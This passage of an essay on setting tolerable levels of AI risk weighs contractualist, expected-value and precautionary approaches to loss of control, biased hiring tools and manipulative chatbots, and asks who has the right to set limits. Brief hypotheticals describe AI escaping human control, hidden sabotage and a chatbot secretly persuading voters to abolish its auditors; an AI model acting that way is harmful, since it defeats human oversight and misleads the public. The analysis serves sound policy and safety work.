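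Joe Horton presents a related dilemma that he calls fatal to limited aggregation. Hart disputes this in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Tomlin's cases are a serious objection to using the principle as a formula, but a weaker objection to the judgement behind it, that a headache and a death differ too much in severity to be traded off, because the alternatives have results at least as hard to accept.

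### When nobody knows who will be harmed

Jones's pain is certain, but a regulator mostly deals with risks. Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome (the **ex ante** view) or the losses people end up with (the **ex post** view).

Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case that Rüger (2018) sets out in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. If life in full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second has an expected value of 9.99. Every parent who cared only about their own child would therefore choose the second.

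About 1,000 children would then die. On the ex post view, a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so everyone should get the safe vaccine. The main problem with this view is that it rules out the risky vaccine for a million children, although that vaccine is clearly better for one child and each child's prospects are the same in either case. Similar reasoning would rule out many ordinary activities, because anything that millions of people do will kill some of them.

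The ex ante view has the opposite problem, because it lets ignorance change what is right. In Rüger's example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the 25 boxes made of heavy glass, leaving those hostages with scars that lower the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, the ex ante view requires saving her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, the first option has an expected value of 9.62 for each hostage and the second 9.52, so the view favours letting him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. But making the glass opaque should not change which option is right. An AI company could likewise weaken its users' complaints by choosing not to find out which of them its product will harm.

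Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes a way round this. Suppose a dust cloud over California will kill exactly one of 40 million people, the one with a certain genetic trait. Nobody knows who that is, but the person's fate is already settled, so Steuwer treats their complaint as being as strong as that of someone facing certain death. If a random process picked the victim instead, each Californian would have only the complaint of someone facing a one in 40 million risk of death. A hiring tool that always gives the same CV the same score is like the dust cloud, because the applicants who will lose are already fixed. The proposal is less helpful for loss of control, where the hidden fact may be whether the model is dangerous at all.

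*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) applies both views to AI. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that will save ten patients from certain death, or fund AI security research that halves a one in a million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives on average, but it lowers each citizen's risk by only 1 in 2 million, so each citizen's claim is very weak beside a patient's. The ex post view adds little support for the research, because the citizens would all die together or not at all, and there will probably be no victims. If they instead ran separate risks of 1 in 2 million, about 50 of them would almost certainly die, and each of those would have a strong ex post complaint.

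Curran's argument is strong against efforts to remove very small risks but weaker against efforts to remove larger ones. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing a tenth of humanity gives each person a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of dying, or about 1 in 2,000 over fifty years. The fifty-year figure adds up one person's risk over time, so it does not require adding up risks to different people.

### Who runs the risk, and who gains

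Hansson thinks that multiplying probability by harm leaves out much of what matters about a risk, including who imposes it on whom. He starts from a right not to have others expose you to risk. They may still do so if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. Road traffic can qualify, because drivers endanger one another and all of them get to travel. Even a very profitable factory does not qualify if it endangers people downstream for the benefit of shareholders elsewhere.

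A regulator who thinks this way has to look behind the total in each of the three cases:

- **Loss of control.** A farmer who never uses AI runs the same risk of dying in a global catastrophe as the developer's chief executive. The developer would have to show that people like the farmer share in the gains, perhaps through cheaper medicine.
- **Discrimination.** The hiring tool fails, because one group carries the extra risk of rejection. If human recruiters are even more biased, the tool may work to the group's advantage, but the system is still unfair.
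- **Manipulation.** The company usually gains at the user's expense. An exception might be a smoker who asks an app to use every trick it can to stop him buying cigarettes.

Hansson also explains why it should not matter that victims are hard to identify. Suppose 1,000 people are exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of leukaemia from 1 to 1.5 per cent. About 15 fall ill, and nobody can tell which five would otherwise have stayed healthy. If the chemical instead raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 per cent, it still makes five people ill, but the increase is too small to distinguish from chance. A small employer's biased hiring tool can escape detection in the same way, but the applicants it rejects lose as much as they would if the bias were detected.

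It is hard to decide what counts as one system under Hansson's view. A developer could claim that the whole modern economy is a system of shared risks and benefits that includes its model. If we start from rights, the developer at least has to make that case to the people at risk. A simpler theory of rights would forbid all imposed risks above some probability, but *Risk Ethics* points out that nobody has found a credible way to set that limit.

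### How the views rank the three harms

In the last example, five million people try to leave a companion app, and messages designed to make them feel guilty persuade a fifth of them to pay £10 a month for another three months. The table compares this harm with the other two in pounds, valuing a death at £1 million and a lost interview at £500. Contractualists would not measure complaints in pounds, so the figures are only a rough guide to how strong each complaint is.

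| | Total for everyone | Each person's prospects (ex ante) | Loss to someone harmed (ex post) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe, 1 in 10,000** | £80 billion | £10 | £100 |
| **Catastrophe, 1 in 1 billion** | £800,000 | 0.01p | 0.1p |
| **Hiring tool** | £30 million | £10 | £500 |
| **Companion app** | £30 million | £6 | £30 |

The ex post figures for the catastrophe are low because they include the chance that it never happens. The views then give these verdicts:

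| View | Which comes first at 1 in 10,000? | Which comes first at 1 in 1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| **Add everything** | Loss of control, by a factor of 2,700; the other two are equal | Discrimination and manipulation, equally |
| **Strongest single complaint, ex ante** | Loss of control and discrimination, equally; manipulation is close behind | Discrimination, then manipulation |
| **Strongest single complaint, ex post** | Discrimination, then loss of control, then manipulation | Discrimination, then manipulation |
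| **Limited aggregation, ex ante** | Loss of control, because all the complaints are similar in size and so all count | Discrimination and manipulation, equally; loss of control does not count |

The ex post verdict at 1 in 10,000 could easily change with the value placed on a death. HSE's £1 million comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, and most people would value avoiding certain death far more highly. At £10 million per death, the complaint about loss of control rises to £1,000 and exceeds the one about discrimination. The figures for the app are the least reliable, because they cover only the users' money and leave out the deception.

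Limited aggregation gives a different answer if the regulator ignores probability and compares the harms themselves. A lost interview is much closer to a headache than to a death, so no number of lost interviews could count against a catastrophe, however unlikely the catastrophe was. The regulator would then have to spend its whole budget on remote dangers. Comparing prospects avoids this, but when the chance is 1 in a billion it leads to the opposite extreme, where the catastrophe does not count however many people it would kill.

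Parfit's argument shows the danger of that extreme. Suppose developers make a million separate decisions, each adding 1 in a billion to the yearly chance of catastrophe. Nobody has a complaint worth considering about any single decision. Together, the decisions bring the yearly chance to about 1 in 1,000 and each person's risk to 1 in 10,000, the highest that HSE tolerates for the public. A regulator who compares individual complaints therefore has to consider the combined risk from all developers, not the risk from one model at a time.

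## Should the level be set by expected value or by precaution?

Regulators who have put the three harms into a common unit still need a rule for handling uncertainty. Under the expected-value rule, for each option they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then choose the option with the highest total. Under the precautionary principle, a family of rules for serious harms, they protect people without waiting for proof of harm.

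Suppose a company can release a medical model now or spend a year making it safe. Releasing it now would save 100,000 lives during that year but might kill all 8 billion people. The two options are equally good if the chance of this is:

100,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 80,000

If the chance is higher, the company should wait. A model that only writes advertising slogans would save nobody during the year, so a far smaller risk would be too high. An F-N line would set the same limit for both models, because it doesn't include benefits.

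The expected-value rule counts benefits and the harm from delay. It is also consistent, so it avoids the contradictions that affect F-N lines. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds draw most on this reasoning, because thresholds focus more on outcomes and general welfare than on individual liberty. Regulators can still build other principles into thresholds. For example, American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

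The rule also works well in the long run, because good and bad luck will roughly cancel out for a regulator who makes thousands of small decisions. This argument is much weaker for the worst forms of loss of control, because no later good luck could make up for human extinction.

### How much risk is economic growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones applied expected value to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the simpler of his two models, society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. In each year consumption grows at a rate g, and there is a chance δ that everyone dies. Society should stop when:

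v(c) = g / δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them.

In an example with invented figures, Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. Since g/δ is then 10, society should keep the AI running until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on the **curvature of utility** (γ), which measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer.

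If γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer at a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the last, and society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is only 5, so society should not start for either value of γ.

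This model leaves out growth that would happen without AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds that growth, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. Jones's second model includes ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year. In that model, people face the risk of extinction only once, when they adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| What AI provides | γ = 1.01 (almost log) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
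|---|---|---|---|
| **10 per cent growth** | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| **Infinite consumption** | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| **10 per cent growth and half the death rate** | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| **Infinite consumption and half the death rate** | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth adds little to wellbeing. On the model's scale, an average American's wellbeing is now 6 and can never exceed 7, so society should accept at most a one-in-seven risk to gain that wealth. Ordinary growth would provide half of the gain anyway, which lowers the limit to one in fourteen, or 7.1 per cent.

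Longer lives raise the limit much more than greater wealth does, because they are measured in the same units as the lives at risk. If γ is 2, a 10 per cent risk is too high for wealth alone but acceptable if AI also halves the death rate. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes a 2024 survey in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 per cent or more.

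The case for taking that risk depends on the alternative. If a less dangerous AI system, built only for medical research, could provide most of the same cures, only the remaining cures should count in favour of the riskier system. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He points out that many people disagree, which could justify stricter limits.

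### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives more weight to the lives that AI might save. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it increases life expectancy when:

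(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. If developers can wait while safety research reduces the risk, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most. Waiting is most valuable when safety improves at a moderate pace, because a long delay is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly and achieves little if it hardly improves.

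Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that people also care about future generations, and that hardly anyone would accept a large risk of extinction for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom's calculation would also justify killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, since this raises the average from 40 years to 42. His argument shows that delay does real harm, but life expectancy alone is a poor way to set a limit.

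Expected value also applies to how much people should spend on reducing the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, derives this formula for the share of national income, s:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones's cautious starting figures are an effectiveness of 0.01, a 1 per cent risk, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying them gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 per cent of its income.

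With his standard assumptions, Jones's full model puts the best amount to spend at 15.8 per cent a year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent but was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. These results ignore future generations. Giving some weight to a future population the size of today's raises the 15.8 per cent to 29.5 per cent.

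In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments should not justify this spending by appealing to the interests of all future people, because that argument would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Expected-value reasoning can lead to strange conclusions when the stakes are large enough. Häggström quotes Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. This follows if the future could contain 10<sup>16</sup> lives, because a 1 in 100 million chance of saving them would save 100 million on average. A government that followed this reasoning could let 50 million people die to carry out a safety measure that would almost certainly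 make no difference.

Philosophers call this **fanaticism**. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the view that, however tiny a probability is, some prize is large enough to make that chance of winning it better than a modest but certain benefit. In the paper's example, a donor can either give $2,000 to a malaria charity and save one life for certain, or fund research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Under expected value, the research is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

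Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive but argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. He also thinks the alternatives are worse. One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on total value, so that each additional happy life counts for less when there have already been many. With such a limit, a donor choosing a charity today might need to know how many people were happy in ancient Egypt.

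In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has an unpalatable feature. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than a 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> chance of working.

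Someone who accepts a tiny extra risk for an enormous gain every time it is offered is reckless, and someone who refuses at some point is timid. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Francis's everyday example of timidity, in *Summary*, is someone who runs out of toilet paper because they might be hit by a car on the way to the shops.

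The philosopher Bradley Monton proposed in 2019 that people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities. But it is hard to decide what counts as one possibility. Suppose a regulator ignores anything less likely than 1 in a million. A company could list 1,000 routes to catastrophe, each with a chance of 1 in 10 million, and the regulator would ignore them all, although the total chance is about 1 in 10,000. The regulator would have to group the routes by outcome before applying the cut-off.

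Schwitzgebel (2024) responds in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* that people can stop using formal decision theory when the values are huge. That is reasonable for the devil's ticket, but a regulator needs another way to decide and has to say when it applies. Fanaticism is also less relevant to AI than it first seems, since forecasters put the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe nearer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in a billion. It matters mainly when people justify small reductions in risk by the enormous number of future lives.

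### When the average has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in 2009 while studying climate change. His **dismal theorem** concerns dangers with a "fat tail", where extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Limited data can produce a fat tail because nobody can rule out a much greater danger than the data suggest. If the loss of wellbeing also grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, securing a little more consumption for the worst case has infinite value. Cost-benefit analysis would then recommend almost any sacrifice today.

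As a simpler example of a fat tail, suppose disasters that kill ten times as many people are always ten times rarer. Disasters that kill between 100 and 1,000 people then cause as many expected deaths as those that kill between 1,000 and 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the size of the largest possible disaster adds the same number of expected deaths to the total.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. People do not give up everything to avoid a tiny chance of an asteroid strike. Jones avoids the infinity by treating death as zero wellbeing, which makes extinction a very large but finite loss. Weitzman knew that capping the worst loss would remove the infinity, but pointed out that the answer would then depend heavily on the cap.

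AI forecasts have a similar problem, even though their total is finite, because the expected value depends mostly on the events about which forecasters know least. At the rates implied by the 2026 panel's median forecasts, disasters with at least 50 deaths would cause an average of about two deaths a year if each killed exactly 50 people. Catastrophes that killed 800 million would cause an average of about 216,000 deaths a year, even under slow progress.

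### Could expected value lead developers to risk extinction?

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that utilitarian developers, who want to maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings, might accept some risk of human extinction for the sake of a much happier universe. If AI systems could be conscious and much happier than people, total wellbeing might be highest in a world that gave AI nearly all the resources. A developer could reason this way without wanting humans to die out. Hendrycks imagines a public vote to keep humans in control, after which utilitarians release a powerful AI anyway because they think it would make better decisions.

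Jones's calculations give some support to this worry. In one of his examples, AI doubles people's lifespans and therefore the population. A utilitarian who cares about total wellbeing and gives future people full weight would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction to achieve that.

One reply is that utilitarians also have strong reasons to be careful. An AI system that escaped human control might have no interest in anyone's wellbeing, including that of other AI systems, and might not be conscious at all. Even someone who wanted a universe full of happy machines would first have to work out how to give AI the right goals. Hendrycks's evidence about how many developers think this way is also weak, because it relies partly on one researcher's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction for moral reasons.

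A more basic reply is that Hendrycks is criticising a view about what has value, not the practice of multiplying value by probability. A regulator can use the expected-value rule and still count only human lives or give human survival exceptional weight. However, the rule will approve a terrible gamble if a developer enters the wrong values, whereas a fixed limit set by someone else would restrict the developer whatever its values.

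### Weak, strong and catastrophic precaution

The precautionary principle comes in several versions. The **weak** version is close to the one governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A regulator who followed it could require companies to test for hidden sabotage by AI before anyone had proved that AI would sabotage anything. Few people object to this version, but it does not specify how much protection is enough.

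A strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982), activities should not go ahead where people do not fully understand their possible harmful effects. Applied literally to AI, this rule would forbid nearly every new model.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. Banning a medical model might prevent some deaths from bad advice, but it might also cause deaths by depriving patients of good advice. A regulator who has to prevent every possible harm can neither ban the model nor allow it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the dangers of new technologies more than the dangers of going without them.

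The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that the principle works if people state it precisely and apply it consistently. They must specify how serious the harm must be, how much evidence is needed, and what precaution should follow. The precaution's own risks must pass the same test. Suppose the rule covers any catastrophe with a scientifically plausible cause. If banning a model would only reduce profits, the rule supports the ban. If the ban would plausibly move the same research to a secret military laboratory, with a similar chance of catastrophe, the rule also counts against the ban. The regulator should then look for other precautions, such as compulsory shutdown tests, and choose the cheapest that works.

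Steel's reply refutes the claim that precaution always contradicts itself. Whether a ban passes its own test is still a difficult factual question, and a small change in what counts as "plausible" can change the answer.

Sunstein supports a version of the precautionary principle for catastrophic risks. Under this version, regulators should take special measures against a possible catastrophe even if they cannot estimate its probability reliably, but they should also consider what those measures cost and whether they create catastrophic risks of their own. This is much closer to expected value, with a margin of safety added for the worst cases.

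### When should the worst case decide?

**Maximin** is a stricter rule under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is absurd, because nobody who followed it would ever cross a road to visit a friend. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that it is reasonable under four conditions:

- People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
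- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
- The dangers are realistic, so that people don't have to guard against every disaster they can imagine.

Loss of control meets the third condition and, according to many experts, the fourth. Whether it meets the first is debatable, because forecasters give probabilities but have no past catastrophes to check them against.

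The second condition is the hardest to settle, and Jones's models help explain why. If γ is 2 or 3 and AI only makes people richer, they have little to gain, since even infinite wealth would barely improve their lives. This is close to the case Gardiner has in mind. If AI also cures most diseases, people who are now dying have a great deal to gain, and for them the cautious option does not guarantee an acceptable minimum. The case for applying maximin to an AI model is therefore stronger if the model automates office work than if it might cure cancer.

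### Keeping options open

Part of the case for caution follows from expected value alone, without a precautionary principle. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the choice between developing and preserving wild land. Development is irreversible, but preserved land can still be developed later. If people expect to learn more about the land's value, waiting has an additional benefit, because they can use what they learn when they decide. Economists call this benefit **option value**, and it should influence even people who are not averse to risk.

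The same reasoning applies to a developer who is considering whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Nobody can recall the copies once they are public. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the model is safe, in which case publishing it is worth £100 million. Otherwise, it will cause £300 million of damage. The expected value of publishing now is:

0.8 × £100 million − 0.2 × £300 million = £20 million

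The developer could instead spend a year on a test that would show for certain whether the model is safe. The delay would reduce the benefit of publishing a safe model to £90 million, but the developer would never publish a dangerous one. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × £90 million, or £72 million. Waiting and then publishing without the test would be worth £12 million, so the other £60 million comes from being able to withhold the model if it is dangerous.

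If the test caught only half of dangerous models, waiting would still be worth £42 million. But if no useful test existed, the developer would do better to publish immediately. Option value justifies a pause only when people use the pause to learn something, which fits Bostrom's finding that delay achieves little when safety research is making no progress.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for a cure. A regulator therefore has to compare the options that each choice rules out. For a model that a company runs on its own servers, a limited release may be better than a ban, because the company can learn from real users and still withdraw the model.

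### The two rules and the three harms

The rules often agree about cheap precautions and disagree mainly about whether to stop an activity altogether.

| | Expected value | Weak precaution | Strong precaution | Do the conditions for maximin hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control** | Spend heavily on safety; go ahead only if the benefits exceed the remaining risk | Test shutdown and monitoring before anyone proves there is danger | Stop until developers show that people will stay in control | Perhaps, unless AI would save many lives |
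| **Discrimination** | Use the least biased method available, including human recruiters | Test for bias before any applicant complains | Forbid the tool until the vendor shows that it is fair | Rarely, because auditors can measure the gap |
| **Manipulation** | Compare the harm from deception with the value of honest advice | Keep records and audit the answers | Forbid persuasive chatbots until developers show that they are harmless | Perhaps for secret influence over a whole country, but not for a pushy sales bot |

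For **loss of control**, suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people is 1 in 100,000, and a better shutdown system would halve it. The system would save an average of 4,000 lives a year, worth £4 billion at HSE's value of £1 million each. If it costs £100 million a year, both rules favour it. The rules disagree if the only way to reduce the risk is to stop using a medical model that saves 20,000 lives a year. Stopping would prevent 8,000 expected deaths a year from the catastrophe, but 20,000 people a year would die without the model, so expected value favours continuing. Maximin favours stopping if avoiding the catastrophe is all that matters.

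Strong precaution is least suitable for discrimination, because forbidding a hiring tool that is less biased than human recruiters leaves the greater bias in place. Expected value avoids this mistake only if the regulator counts fairness as an outcome.

For **manipulation**, suppose an audit costs £2 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of uncovering a hidden campaign in time to prevent £500 million of harm. Its expected benefit is £500,000, so it is not worth its cost. But that probability is little more than a guess, and at 1 in 100 its expected benefit would be £5 million. Weak precaution favours the audit despite this uncertainty if the audit counts as cost-effective, but judging that requires an estimate of the same probability. An audit that also checks for bias would be easier to justify under either rule.

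### What counts as reversible?

A common proposal is to use precaution for irreversible harms, and cost-benefit analysis with later correction for reversible ones. Loss of control would then fall under precaution, and discrimination and manipulation mostly under cost-benefit analysis. The proposal is appealing because people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it and are still able to correct it.

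But irreversibility alone is a poor test for when to choose precaution over expected value. Every death is irreversible, yet governments use cost-benefit analysis to decide which dangerous road junctions to rebuild. If every irreversible loss triggered precaution, the rule would cover almost everything. The proposal also needs a condition on the size of the harm, such as Sunstein's requirement that the loss be catastrophic.

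Discrimination can be easy or hard to reverse, depending on how much of it carries over from one year to the next. Suppose a hiring tool creates a 2-point gap in interview rates every year. Rejected applicants also gain less experience, so part of the previous year's gap remains:

next year's gap = 2 points + k × this year's gap

If k is 0.5, the gap settles at 4 points. Once the vendor removes the bias, it falls to 2 points after one year and 1 point after two. If k is 0.95, the gap approaches 40 points and takes more than 13 years to halve once the bias is removed. If k is 1 or more, the gap never closes without help such as training or compensation. The tool's bias is the same in all three cases, so an auditor who examined only the tool could not tell whether the harm was reversible.

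American housing is an example of slow recovery. In the 1930s a federal agency drew maps that rated many Black neighbourhoods as the riskiest places to lend. Congress outlawed racial discrimination in housing in 1968, but the economists Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder found in 2021 that the maps had lowered home ownership and house values for decades. Other researchers dispute how much of the damage the maps caused. Still, the law could change much faster than families could rebuild lost wealth.

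Public trust can recover, but it may take years. In 1998 a medical paper wrongly linked the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, to autism. The share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 80 per cent in 2003–04, and took roughly another decade to recover. By then, an outbreak around Swansea in Wales had led to more than 1,000 reported measles cases, many in children who had missed the vaccine.

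Trust returned partly because journalists and scientists could investigate the claim and expose it. Hidden manipulation may leave them nothing to investigate. If a chatbot secretly persuades voters to abolish the body that audits chatbots, the change is reversible in principle, since a later parliament could restore the body. But voters would first have to discover that someone had misled them, without help from the auditors who were best placed to tell them.

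It would be better to use precaution only where people will not be able to detect and correct the harm before it becomes catastrophic, and expected value elsewhere. Loss of control, discrimination and manipulation each include cases of both kinds. Engineers can correct an AI system that disobeys an instruction if they can still switch it off, and a refund can repair much of the harm from a manipulative subscription. By contrast, a biased system for allocating school places may need precaution, even though no single decision is catastrophic, if it determines children's qualifications for life and nobody plans to check it until they have grown up.

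## Who has the right to set the level?

Whichever rule a regulator uses, somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. An economist at an AI company might find the best balance between new cures and the chance of catastrophe, and a farmer who has never heard of the company could still object that nobody asked her. Political philosophers treat this as a question of **legitimacy**, the right to make decisions that bind other people, including those who disagree.

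### What makes a decision legitimate?

The simplest answer is that the people exposed to a risk must consent to it. One principle in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* is that industry should not significantly increase the natural risks of people's daily lives "without our personal consent". Taken literally, a consent requirement gives everyone at risk a veto, so a risk to the whole world would need the agreement of 8 billion people. Limiting the requirement to significant increases makes it workable, but someone still has to decide which increases are significant.

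The forecasting panel's slow-progress estimate gives each person about a 1 in 37,000 yearly chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. This adds only 0.3 per cent to the average background risk of 1 in 100 that HSE used. But for a ten-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly risk of death is about 1 in 10,000, the increase is 27 per cent.

Democratic authorisation gives each person an equal say instead of a veto. A voter who loses still had the same influence as everyone else and may win next time. This works best when the people who face the risk are also the people who can vote.

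Expertise is a third possible source of legitimacy, though the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. An engineer can estimate how often a reactor core will melt, but cannot use engineering to settle whether cheap electricity is worth that risk.

A decision may also be legitimate because of how people reached it. Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed this idea for health services, which have to refuse some treatments even though patients, doctors and taxpayers disagree about the principles for choosing. They require decision-makers to publish their reasons, rely on considerations that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, and allow appeals and revisions. They also require somebody to enforce these three conditions. An AI developer that met all four would publish the chance of disaster it tolerates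 and give outsiders a way to challenge it.

A fair procedure is the easiest of the four to provide for AI, because it does not require everyone's agreement or a reliable estimate of the risk. But a company could publish excellent reasons for a risk it had no right to take, so somebody still needs the authority to decide.

### Should companies set their own limits?

AI companies know their own models best and can change a safeguard within days, whereas a new law can take years. Norway's regulations similarly require offshore oil operators to write their own acceptance criteria for major accidents and environmental damage, because the operators are fully responsible for finding and controlling hazards. The EU's Code of Practice also leaves the criteria to AI companies.

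Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, used expected utility theory to examine the Norwegian practice. They concluded that if a country uses risk acceptance criteria at all, the authorities should write them, because criteria written by an industry would not in general serve society as a whole.

Suppose an oil spill would do £1 billion of damage. The operator would pay £200 million of that, and fishermen, coastal towns and taxpayers would bear the rest. A better valve costs £5 million and reduces the chance of a spill by 1 percentage point. It would reduce society's expected losses by £10 million but the operator's by only £2 million, so the operator has a reason to write a criterion it can meet without the valve.

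Stricter liability would narrow this gap by making the operator pay for more of the damage, but no company can pay more than it owns. At HSE's value of £1 million per death, a catastrophe that killed 800 million people would cost £800 trillion, and a company worth £1 trillion could lose at most 1/800 of that. Its executives might die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but they also stand to gain much more than most people if the gamble succeeds.

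The argument against letting companies choose the limit is strong, but it still allows them to measure the risk, provided somebody checks their work. It also does not show that the authorities will choose well, and the alternatives have not proved easy in Norway. *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, from Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, describes a comparison of four ways to regulate the criteria, all of which had advantages and disadvantages.

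Makers of food and medicines are not the sole judges of their products' safety. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) see no good reason to treat AI differently. They call it "chilling" that Google alone decided how to define a danger threshold for its Gemini models, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. They want outsiders to help choose the thresholds as well as check them. They also doubt that joint industry initiatives are independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all the funding.

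Even AI companies do not always claim the right to set the level of tolerable risk. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, complains that AI executives say only the government can slow them down, while the government says the market will set the pace. Both add that a race with China leaves them no choice.

### Have developers replaced democratic thresholds?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that because governments have not agreed on tolerable levels of risk for AI, companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the decision. They say these groups justify weaker limits, especially for military uses, by appealing to an arms race with China and to speculative existential risks.

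They also accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means using the terms of safety engineering with looser meanings. In the nuclear industry, a safety case is a documented argument that a particular plant meets an established standard. If an AI company uses the term for an argument that its model seems unlikely to cause harm, with no external limit for the model to meet, the term suggests more assurance than the company has given.

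Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, the engineer behind the revealed-preference approach, who also worked on the atomic bomb. Starr thought that in a democracy, a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. He considered it a sign of autocracy when technical experts also decide how much risk people must bear. He also thought that the way people add up harm is political. He believed that autocracies and armies put too much weight on the collective, while democracies also consider how much each individual loses.

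The charge is convincing where AI enters systems that already have safety limits. If an air force puts a language model into a weapons system and holds the model to a looser standard than the rest of the system, the air force has lowered an existing threshold. The charge is less convincing for general-purpose chatbots, because no democratic body had set a threshold for them that developers could replace.

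It also groups together people who want opposite things. Some companies cite competition with China as a reason to move faster, but many people most worried about extinction, such as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want much stricter limits than any government has imposed.

Broad democratic deliberation played a smaller part in setting the older American thresholds than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest when they describe it as the main source. Regulators worked out the aviation limit from accident records, and Starr inferred what people would accept without asking them. Elected politicians sometimes decided, as when British ministers ruled on Canvey Island, but officials and engineers usually chose the numbers first.

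### Public bodies

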